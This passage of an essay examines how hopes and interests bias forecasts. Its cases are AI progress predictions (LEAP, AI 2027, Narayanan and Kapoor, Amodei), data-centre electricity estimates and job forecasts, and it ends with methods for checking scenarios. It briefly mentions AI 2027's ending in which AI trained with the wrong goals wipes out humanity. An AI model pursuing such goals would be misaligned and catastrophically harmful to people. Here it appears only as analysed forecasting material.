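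The institute's newer panel began in 2025 and includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, reported that the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But a reader objected that the question had asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030, which is a forecast of opinion. Experts can misjudge their colleagues' opinions, as the digital-minds survey found.

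### How far each group missed

Some of the panel's shorter forecasts have now come due. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026), published in October 2026, compares them with 18 months of progress. Benjamin Todd has a stake in the conclusion. He is a member of the panel, and in March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, which looks better if almost everyone underestimated AI. He also chose which forecasts to discuss. But anyone can check the results, and Todd grades many of his own forecasts as too slow.

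The table gives the signed errors. Underestimating progress gives a negative error when the forecast is a score or an amount of money, and a positive error when it is a date. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Forecast value | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | −62 points |
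| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | −30 points |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% | −1.7 points |
| When AI can do three-hour tasks with 80% reliability | Most forecasters | End of 2026 | April 2026 | +8 months |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 | −$10bn |

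Three of these forecasts were for the end of 2026, so their final errors will probably be larger. Todd's forecasts on the first two measures were higher than most other people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more.

According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The selection argument implied that researchers' dates would be too early and outsiders' dates closer to the truth, but on these questions the outsiders were further off. Optimists may still be more likely to enter the field. If so, their optimism offset part of an error that all three groups made, much as the Japanese importers' self-interest brought their yen forecasts closer to the truth.

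Company leaders were the main group that expected too much, though Todd thinks only slightly. He thinks someone who heard them promise a result in six months and allowed six to 18 months would have done pretty well. An error of a few months is small compared with other people's errors of years, but it can be large relative to the time promised. A result promised in six months that takes 18 has taken three times as long.

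AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions and marked four as wrong. Three of the four came from company leaders. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions is a very small sample, and the site picks the most prominent ones, which are probably bolder than average.

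The two verdicts differ partly because the website counts a late success as a failure. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's AI, Claude, had written more than 90 per cent of the company's code in September. The prediction still failed, because this was only one company and it happened after Amodei's deadline. But an investor who had planned for it to come true a year late would have been better prepared than one who had dismissed it.

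Safety advocates have no single track record, but their best-known forecast, AI 2027, also predicted progress that was too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later about 75 per cent. Nobody seems to have collected sceptics' dated forecasts in the same way, perhaps because sceptics more often reject other people's dates than offer their own.

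Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and he judges that they were right. So they erred mainly in predicting AI's capabilities and sales.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors, neither of which is wishful thinking. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he didn't know whether this would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Energy forecasters faced the same choice in the 1970s, and extending the recent trend turned out to be wrong. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If a score doubles from 2 to 4 per cent in one period, the same rate of progress could later take it from 10 to 20 per cent, but he expected it to reach only something closer to 12.

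### The surprise in mathematics

The largest errors were about mathematics. The researchers surveyed in 2023 thought AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Over 1,000 researchers answered a similar question in December 2024, and their median date was about 2054.

OpenAI published a solution to one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, in September 2026. Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. A computer has checked every step of that proof. Measured against 2026, the signed error of the 2024 survey is

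2054 − 2026 = +28 years.

Respondents to the 2023 survey forecast when AI would solve such a problem "without more input from humans". Understanding AI reported in November 2026 that Alpöge had guided Claude's approach, so the Riemann proof alone does not quite meet that description. The institute's panel forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assist in solving one, and the proof does meet that condition. The panel's experts gave it a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and 60 per cent by 2040. Todd gave it 7 per cent by December 2027.

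One surprise counts against a 10 per cent forecast but does not prove it wrong, since events with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. It counts more heavily when the same people also underestimated how well AI would do on most of the other tests of its abilities.

Preferences don't explain this error well, because experts, superforecasters and the public all gave similar probabilities, although they presumably had quite different hopes for AI. Many of them seem to have believed, as Todd had, that in mathematics AI might be good at hard problems with known answers and still struggle to produce new insights. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem that needs insight. They thought its age suggested that nobody was about to solve it, but they mainly argued that insights are so hard to predict that forecasters should allow for very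 large errors.

A few people did expect the breakthrough, including Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who predicted it in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for criticizing AI companies, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt has invested in AI, and Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting it. Each gave the answer that suited him, so knowing their interests would not have helped anyone decide which of them to believe.

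### Interest and accuracy

Across the groups, forecasters with an obvious interest in the outcome have not made larger errors. Company leaders had the most money at stake and came fairly close, while superforecasters, whose main incentive was to be accurate, were among the least accurate. The direction of the leaders' errors does fit their interest, since they stood to gain from high expectations and predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. Unlike other forecasters, they could also see their companies' unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones. Because they had that control, their wishes were partly evidence of what would happen, as with the company that wants to open a factory.

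The groups might rank very differently after a slow period. Suppose generalist forecasters expect a test score to rise by 10 points in a year and company leaders expect 45. If it rises by 40, the leaders are off by 5 points and the generalists by 30. If it rises by 12, the generalists are off by 2 and the leaders by 33. The ranking reverses even though the forecasts and the motives behind them are the same. In a fast period, forecasts of rapid progress look good whether they came from evidence, hope or a need to impress investors.

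Asking many questions doesn't solve this problem, because the answers are not independent. The same improvements in AI raised mathematics and programming scores and helped increase revenue, so five errors in the same direction may amount to little more than one. British traffic officials would likewise have looked too cautious in 1988, a year before they published forecasts that proved far too high.

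Earlier AI forecasts also erred in the opposite direction, by predicting human-level AI too soon. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 predictions of human-level AI whose dates had already passed, most of them made before enthusiasm for AI collapsed in the 1980s and 1990s. That record is one-sided too, because until human-level AI exists, only predictions that were too early can be proved wrong. Most of the long-range predictions, including the panel's date of 2050 for AGI, are still unresolved.

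## Where values enter scenarios of AI's effects

An AI timeline can stop at the date when a machine becomes able to do something, but an impact scenario also has to describe what people then do with the machine. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates three stages: what AI can do, how widely organisations use it, and how society changes as a result. Tests can measure what AI can do, but forecasters need assumptions about laws, companies and public taste for the other two stages.

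Suppose an AI can diagnose skin cancer better than a dermatologist. Patients will benefit only if regulators approve it, insurers pay for it, clinics buy it and patients trust it. If these conditions are independent and each has a 50 per cent chance of being met, the chance of all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Both estimates are defensible for a product that doesn't exist yet, so two forecasters with different hopes can disagree tenfold without either making an obvious mistake. They may also disagree about what counts as harm, so if patients get quicker diagnoses and dermatologists lose work, one may call the result a success and the other a disaster.

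Many of these statements are also hard to score. In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that by late 2026 AI has taken some jobs and created others, which could hardly turn out false. They also describe a protest against AI by 10,000 people in Washington in late 2026, which anyone could check.

### Forecast, warning or hope

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which an American company automates AI research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one ending the AI wipes out humanity, and in the other the United States slows down and keeps control. The same month, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a much more hopeful essay that Dario Amodei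 of Anthropic published in October 2024, describes AI defeating most diseases within about a decade.

| | AI 2027 | AI as Normal Technology | Machines of Loving Grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | To predict as accurately as possible | To set out a worldview | To show how good the future could be |
| Offered as | A forecast, which many read as a warning | A forecast of the median outcome, with policy advice | A hope, with forecasts inside it |
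| Authors' policy aims | Slow the race to superintelligence | Prepare society for shocks without restricting who can build powerful AI | Keep democracies ahead and limit rivals' access to chips |
| Deciding assumptions | AI greatly speeds up AI research; rivals race; training gives AI the wrong goals | Adoption takes decades; people using AI keep up with AI | Powerful AI comes soon; somebody deals with the dangers; biology speeds up tenfold |

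Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that AI 2027 was "not a recommendation or exhortation", although in their original preface they also hoped for a conversation about how to steer towards a good future. Several of them had reasons to care about what the forecast said. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because he thought it was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that Thomas Larsen had run a group that advises politicians on AI, and that Jonas Vollmer worked for an investment firm with an early stake in Anthropic. Someone who wants regulation and someone who owns shares in an AI company could both gain from a forecast of rapid progress. These interests could have biased the forecast, but they don't show that the forecasters' wishes changed any of its numbers.

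In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published its policy aims as a separate scenario, *AI 2040*, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo calls a verified deal between the two countries the least bad plan he knows of. He testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to write AI 2027, calls the new plan "a wish list" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

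This scenario is clearly labelled as normative, but it still contains forecasts, including the 2030 date and the group's claim that the plan is plausible enough to aim for. A reader replied that the scenario rests on the unstated assumption that politicians will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the world by 2028, and that it leaves out the possibility of a government taking over the AI companies.

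Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a description, a prediction and a prescription. They want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm, and they oppose nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can have powerful AI. One of their reasons is the moral principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. This is a legitimate argument about policy, and it would distort their forecast only if it also lowered their estimate of the danger. Readers can't check whether it did, because Narayanan and Kapoor give no probabilities. The two argue that probabilities of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, since there are no similar past events to count.

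In *AI is not normal technology*, a critic suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and admits to wanting this too. Even if the critic is right, this is a selection effect among readers and isn't evidence of how Narayanan and Kapoor reached their view.

Amodei openly described an optimistic scenario, a world in which everything goes right. He wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. When Anthropic cited the essay in its advice to the US government in March 2025, it wrote that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and left out the possibility of a much longer wait. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* put the chance of the prediction coming true at about 6 per cent. Anthropic benefits when governments and investors think powerful AI is close, so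 wishful thinking may have contributed to the firmer forecast. Its staff may equally have become more confident after five months of progress.

### The assumptions that decide the outcome

In AI 2027, nearly everything depends on AI speeding up AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that researchers with AI improve their methods as much in one week as they would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier rises to 3 in January 2027, and by the end of that year AI has gone from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that year's progress could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster, so it could take five years, long enough for elections and new laws, or about ten weeks, during which a parliament might not sit.

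In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones are useful even when unlikely. A story with ten independent steps, each 80 per cent likely, has only about an 11 per cent chance of coming true in full. Readers can easily forget this because each step sounds reasonable.

The choice of year made AI 2027 more alarming than its writers' average view. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's and Larsen's were 2031. In their defence, the scenario matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. They added a note about their longer medians in November 2025, after many people had taken 2027 as the date they expected.

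Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion depends most on how quickly people adopt AI. They point out that electricity brought factories little benefit for almost 40 years after the first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around it. They also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. A writer can make adoption look rapid by quoting the 40 per cent or slow by quoting the 0.5. Working hours are the better guide to economic effects, but the top of that estimate is seven times the bottom.

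Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast also relies partly on a policy they support. They expect AI to spread slowly in dangerous uses because regulators often insist on safety, and they write that governments "can and must" regulate new dangerous uses as they appear. If governments don't, adoption could be faster than forecast. Forecasters of denser American cities relied on zoning reform in much the same way, but Narayanan and Kapoor have better evidence because safety rules for medicines and aircraft already exist.

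They also assume that AI will not become much more capable than people who use AI as a tool. This led them to the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. In spring 2025 a team of professional forecasters led the best AI systems by 20 points per question in a comparison run by the forecasting site Metaculus. By summer 2026 the lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, as Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. AI has not clearly beaten the human team, so the prediction has held so far, but the trend is against it. People could also disagree about what counts as "meaningfully" outperforming humans.

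Amodei's central forecast is that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speedup. Suppose a drug now takes five years of laboratory research and seven years of trials and approval. If AI makes only the research ten times faster, the total falls from 12 years to 7.5, which is only 1.6 times faster. For the whole process to become ten times faster, trials and approval would have to speed up as much as the research. Amodei anticipated this objection and replied that trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work, so better drugs would need less testing. He may be right, but regulators would still have to agree, so his forecast also depends on a political decision.

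### What the opponents agreed on

In November 2025 the AI 2027 team and Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years without finding any. Both sides expected AI to behave like a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They also agreed that if it arrived and came into use within a decade, the normal-technology view would have failed.

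Their policy aims overlapped more than their reputations suggested. They all wanted AI companies to disclose their safety measures, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers. They also agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably share human values, and that AI should not control critical systems.

The agreement makes the dispute harder to settle. If both sides expect the world of early 2029 to look much like today's, events before then can do little to show which side is right, and people's general outlook has more influence on what they believe. Both sides can also be wrong about what they agree on. They expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. About a year after that prediction, Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician guided its approach, and mathematics may not be what they meant by science, but the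 prediction already looks too cautious.

Both sides have since revised or clarified their positions. By the time of the joint essay, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had moved their median dates for strong AGI later, to 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. In 2026 the AI 2027 team shortened its timelines again. People who merely wanted an early date would have been less willing to move it later, so these revisions are evidence against the fourth mark of contamination, resistance to contrary evidence.

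The team also changed what its dates mean. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Their earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but some forecasts did not. The new dates are therefore projections, and government intervention would not prove them wrong. In a footnote, they also admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose the inputs. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the output of a simpler model.

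Narayanan and Kapoor have mostly clarified where their argument applies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they explain that slow adoption protects jobs but not computer networks, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change. They still prefer resilience to restrictions on what companies can release.

It is still hard to say what would prove them wrong. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their own later explanation, describes the worldview as almost tautological. The journalist Derek Thompson lists things that they consider normal for a new technology, including financial bubbles, monopolies, job losses and a chaotic period before regulation catches up, so a great deal could go wrong without contradicting them. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan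 said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That period is almost over, but without a measure of "fairly general", his supporters and critics can each say the result proves them right.

### Better on technology than on politics

AI 2027 gives enough dates and numbers for its predictions to be checked. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, up from about 65 per cent in February. The table compares some of the scenario's predictions with what happened, using the team's own grading and, for the 2026 revenue figure, Todd's.

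| Prediction in AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's revenue reaches $18bn a year in late 2025 | About $20bn |
| An AI company is worth $500bn by June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's revenue reaches $38bn a year by September 2026 | About $65bn |
| China starts merging its AI companies by mid-2026 | No sign of it |
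| Leading company can keep out top criminal hackers by mid-2026 | Not achieved, in the team's judgement |
| More Americans name AI as a major problem | No rise in the survey the team used |

The technical and commercial predictions were mostly close. The predictions about governments and public opinion were less accurate, and the team calls public concern its biggest error. The team expected governments and the public to treat AI as more urgent than they did. That could reflect the hopes of people who want governments to act. But people who think AI is the world's most important issue would also expect others to notice sooner, whatever they hoped for. The team erred in the other direction on revenue, underestimating the growth of companies it worries about.

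The team graded its own predictions, and the result depends on how it combined the measures. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo could have reported an average pace of 75 per cent by counting every prediction equally, but they chose a lower figure because nearly half the predictions concerned computing power and they did not want that subject to dominate. They also disclosed an error in a graph they had published with the scenario. The length of coding task AI could handle was growing at 66 per cent of the predicted pace when measured against the faulty graph, but was slightly ahead when measured against the corrected one. These choices are some evidence that they were not trying to make their predictions look good.

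Kokotajlo's older scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, shows the same pattern. He wrote it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and described each year up to 2026. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, compares its claims with events. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, AI agents, and training runs costing more than $100 million that companies could pay for from sales. He also expected a flood of AI propaganda, AI that changed people's political views, and an internet divided into ideological versions, such as one for conservative Christians. None of these happened on the scale he described. Kokotajlo has accepted much of this verdict, saying that he "basically missed" on propaganda and was "probably just wrong" about persuasion.

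He was predicting things he feared, so dread may have raised his estimates. But he also worried about rapid technical progress, and his forecasts of that held up. Nardo's simpler explanation is that computing power and test scores follow steady trends that a forecaster can extend, while the actions of voters and the Chinese government do not. Without trends, forecasters rely more on judgement, which leaves more room for fear and hope, though this record does not show that either affected the result. Nardo belongs to the same forecasting community, which makes the criticism of its political record more convincing than the praise for its technical one.

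### Electricity for computers

Electricity use is the effect of AI that most resembles the older cases. Meters record it, and companies that sell power and those that want to save it have opposite interests in the forecast. In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills published an article in *Forbes* headlined "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". They claimed that the internet already used 8 per cent of American electricity, and thought it reasonable to expect the digital economy to use half within a decade. Mills had written the underlying report for the Greening Earth Society, a group created by an association of coal-burning utilities.

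Mills had used end-use analysis, which had worked well for California's air conditioners, but his inputs were wrong. He assumed that a typical computer and its accessories needed about 1,000 watts. Later that year, Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that an ordinary computer and screen used roughly 150, which alone cut the estimate for each machine by a factor of almost seven. After correcting the other inputs as well, they concluded that Mills had overstated the internet's electricity use about eightfold and that the true share was nearer 1 per cent.

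The forecast was also wrong. In 2010 American data centres, the buildings full of computers that run the internet, used about 2 per cent of the country's electricity. Even with every home and office computer included, the total would have been far below half.

This case has three of the four marks of contamination. The error favoured the coal industry, which paid for the work. It came from inputs that Mills could have measured but set far too high. And he returned to the argument in 2013 with *The Cloud Begins with Coal*, a report sponsored by two coal and mining groups. The fourth mark, an opposite error by people with the opposite preference, is missing. Koomey worked at a laboratory that promotes energy efficiency, but his estimate was about right rather than too low. The evidence for contamination is reasonable, and stronger than for any of the three AI scenarios. It does not prove strategic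 misrepresentation, because Mills may have believed his figures, and the coal group may have chosen him for that reason.

People with no connection to coal also spread the 8 per cent figure. George W. Bush repeated it in his 2000 presidential campaign. Berkeley Lab's *What Can History Teach Us About Energy Forecasts* (2002) describes a paper by Koomey and others on how energy analysts and journalists unwittingly helped spread inaccurate figures.

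The laboratory's own forecasts have been both too high and too low. In 2007 its researchers helped to write a government report warning that American data centres might use more than 100 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) a year by 2011. They used roughly 70 to 85 TWh in 2010. In 2016 the laboratory projected 73 TWh for 2020, but it later estimated that data centres had already passed that level in 2018. The researchers more likely failed to foresee the rapid gains in efficiency after 2007, and then the arrival of AI chips that use a lot of power, than let a constant preference for saving energy shape their forecasts, since such a preference would not explain errors in both directions.

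| Source | What it covers | Electricity use | Who pays | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab, 2024 | US data centres in 2028 | 325–580 TWh | US Department of Energy | Congress, which asked for it |
| International Energy Agency, 2025 | World data centres in 2030 | About 945 TWh | Mainly member governments | Governments and energy companies |
| International Energy Agency, 2025 | World data centres in 2035 | 700–1,700 TWh | Mainly member governments | Governments and energy companies |

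For comparison, American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity, and the world's used about 415 TWh in 2024. Both organisations base their projections on assumptions about how many AI chips companies will install, how heavily they will use them and how efficient the chips will be. Neither has an obvious stake in a high or low number, and their wide ranges suggest caution. But a campaigner against data centres can quote the 580 TWh figure and a company that wants planning permission can quote the 325 TWh one, so readers' preferences can still determine which figure becomes well known.

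Other forecasters have more at stake. Many American utilities earn a regulated return on what they build, so they gain if regulators believe that demand will soar. Developers often ask several utilities to connect the same data centre, and a forecaster who adds up all the requests will count it more than once. Amory Lovins's institute, by contrast, would rather see the country save energy. All of these interests could distort forecasts, but nobody can yet show that they have by comparing the forecasts with meter readings, because the target years haven't arrived.

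Even an honest figure can give the wrong impression if the forecaster chooses an unhelpful measure. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that AI would draw up to 33 gigawatts in the United States in 2026, which they gave as 2.5 per cent of the country's generating capacity. Most power stations stand idle or run below full power for much of the year, while data centres run day and night. If AI drew 33 gigawatts all year, it would use

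33 GW × 8,760 hours = 289 TWh.

Americans use about 4,300 TWh a year, so AI's share would be 6.7 per cent. The true share would be somewhat lower, since 33 gigawatts was a peak. Still, AI's share can look more than twice as large when measured against electricity use instead of power station capacity. The AI 2027 team had no evident reason to make AI's power use look small, and probably picked a convenient measure.

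### One set of job figures, two futures

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent. A year later, Thompson pointed out that American unemployment was still below 5 per cent and that employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite these figures as evidence of slow adoption and think such mass job losses are unlikely.

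But the AI 2027 team had expected much the same figures. In the joint essay, its members agreed that people who lose tasks to AI will probably be able to switch to others until strong AGI arrives. Only then would they expect the job market to change completely. Evidence should change someone's mind only if it is more likely under one view than the other:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if A is right / chance of the evidence if B is right)

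If the slow view and the AI 2027 view both implied a 90 per cent chance of low unemployment in 2026, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. If Amodei's warning implied only a 60 per cent chance of unemployment this low by now, the figures reduce its odds by a third relative to the slow view. They don't rule it out, because his five years run until 2030.

Radiology has become a favourite example for the same reason. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. Prospect contrasts this with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that uses AI widely and has hired more radiologists. Someone who expects AI to help workers can conclude that it makes radiologists more valuable, while someone who expects it to replace workers can conclude that Hinton was right but too early. A more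 useful study would compare how hiring of beginners changes in occupations where AI already does most of the tasks and in similar occupations where it does few. Such a change may not show up in the unemployment rate, because a firm can leave a junior post unfilled without dismissing anyone.

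## Checking a scenario before its outcome is known

Nobody can yet calculate a signed error for a scenario that runs to 2030 or 2035. But readers could have found several of the failures in the older forecasts on the day of publication, such as a goal that looked like a forecast or an input taken from the convenient end of its range. Each check below looks for one such failure in a new scenario.

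### Labels and deciding assumptions

A reader can mark each claim in a scenario as a forecast, a projection or a recommendation. In "AI will do most legal research by 2030, so law schools should admit fewer students", the first half is a forecast and the second a recommendation. If the author adds the condition "provided that courts accept it", the first half becomes a projection. Marking claims this way helps prevent misreadings. Smil graded Lovins's energy mix as a prediction, although Lovins had drawn it as a goal. People quoted Nelson's projected surplus of 22 million houses without the two other projections he printed beside it.

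Labelling takes little more than time, but an author can evade it by calling everything a projection, as the population agencies did. The remedy is to ask how likely the projection's assumed conditions are. Any answer makes the projection a forecast, and without an answer the author has no grounds for presenting the result as the central case.

Next, the reader finds the assumption that most affects the result by varying each input across its defensible range while holding the others constant, as with the share of compact homes in the forecasts of American driving. The reader then asks who chose that input and from what alternatives. Asking this could have exposed Mills's assumption that a computer uses 1,000 watts.

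People may also make better choices when they have to explain them. The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes a study of financial decisions. People who expected to justify how they had reached a decision searched more thoroughly for information and made better judgements overall.

This check can miss a bias spread over many inputs. Lave's rail planners biased every input a little, so no single one would have stood out. A reader should also move all the inputs to the less favourable ends of their ranges at once. An author can shield a favourite input from the check by giving it a narrow range, which is a reason to let somebody else set the ranges. Varying the inputs also won't reveal a fault in the model's structure, and such a fault may have caused much of the shortfall in American rail passengers.

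### Reversing the moral sign

If an argument stops convincing a reader when only their attitude to the outcome changes, that attitude was part of what made it convincing. For example, when Zimmer of Lyft predicted that private car ownership would nearly end, a planner who wanted fewer cars might have considered him well informed. If the same planner had believed that the end of car ownership would leave poor families stranded, they would have been quicker to notice that Zimmer ran a ride-hailing company, even though the prediction and the evidence were the same.

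This check guards against the habit of questioning only unwelcome results. In *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, 662 people who either believed in or doubted the effects of violent video games rated the quality of two studies. Believers gave an average of 4.71 to the study that found an effect and 3.21 to the one that found none. Sceptics gave 3.36 and 4.15 respectively. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because good grounds for a belief are also grounds to suspect a study that contradicts it, but the two groups can't have had equally good grounds.

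In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested a remedy for bias in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers told some participants to consider the opposite possibility, or gave them materials that made it more obvious. In both experiments, this corrected bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

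The debiasing review describes a version in which people asked themselves whether they would have judged a study's quality the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. This weakened the bias. Reversing the moral sign is similar, but it keeps the finding and changes whether the reader would welcome it, so the experiments support it only indirectly.

Later results were good but uneven. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less influenced by a figure they had been given if they first listed arguments against it. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, an experiment on how buyers rate suppliers, considering the opposite lowered an average cost rating from 6.21 to 5.75 but had no detectable effect on the service rating. According to the debiasing review, considering an alternative explanation had no effect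 when people found it implausible. A forecaster who can't imagine being wrong may therefore get little from the exercise.

Reversing the sign takes minutes, but a forecaster can defeat the test by simply answering "yes, I would still be convinced". A stricter test is to give the reversed version to readers who haven't seen the original. The reversal should change only the forecaster's own attitude, because other people's wishes can be evidence of what will happen.

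### Adoption and success

Some supporters of denser cities ran two predictions together, that governments would adopt their policies and that the policies would work. Separating them takes one line:

chance of the outcome = (chance of adoption × chance of the outcome if adopted) + (chance of no adoption × chance of the outcome anyway)

Suppose an author thinks a safety law would give a country an 80 per cent chance of avoiding some kind of AI accident, compared with 50 per cent without the law. If parliament has a 30 per cent chance of passing it, the chance of avoiding the accident is

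0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59, or 59 per cent.

An author who took the law for granted would have said 80. The same separation would help with Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption, which relies partly on regulators doing what the two recommend.

The method makes a scenario less stirring, because an author has to put a number on the chance of political defeat. People who want a low answer can also misuse it by dividing one step into several, since almost anything looks improbable after enough multiplication. Two rules limit this. Each probability must assume that the earlier steps have already happened, and the total must include other routes to the same outcome, which the second half of the formula adds.

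### Giving an opponent the disputed inputs

*Growing Cooler* and the National Research Council's committee each used their own estimate of how much Americans would build. A more demanding test is to run a scenario with the opponent's figure for the disputed input. If the conclusion still holds, the author's choice of that input can't have produced it.

Scientists have a fuller version called adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with conflicting theories design a study together. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Most said the work was harder than usual and the result better than their other publications. About 34 per cent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted and 24 per cent that nobody's had, while the rest said it was complicated. None said the results favoured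 the opponent's view over their own, and five complained that the opponent hadn't moved far enough. The survey relied on participants' own judgements, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so it probably makes the method look better than it is.

In the trial closest to an AI scenario, people worried about AI discussed it with sceptics. The worried group's median forecast fell only from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' hardly moved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that many participants did not attribute even these changes to the project's arguments. Haste and misunderstanding don't explain the result, because the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's case well.

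The trial failed to produce agreement but did better at locating the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking. They differed over how soon AI would go far beyond human ability, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A scenario's author could give those inputs to the other side.

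An author can rig the exercise by choosing a weak opponent, or one who shares the author's hopes. Two employees of an AI company may argue about dates while both hope that investors expect growth. An opponent can also spoil a scenario by supplying an absurd number. It helps if both sides give reasons and agree on a range before either sees the result, and if they have a referee. One referee described in the survey by Isch and colleagues analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which.

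### Starting from past cases

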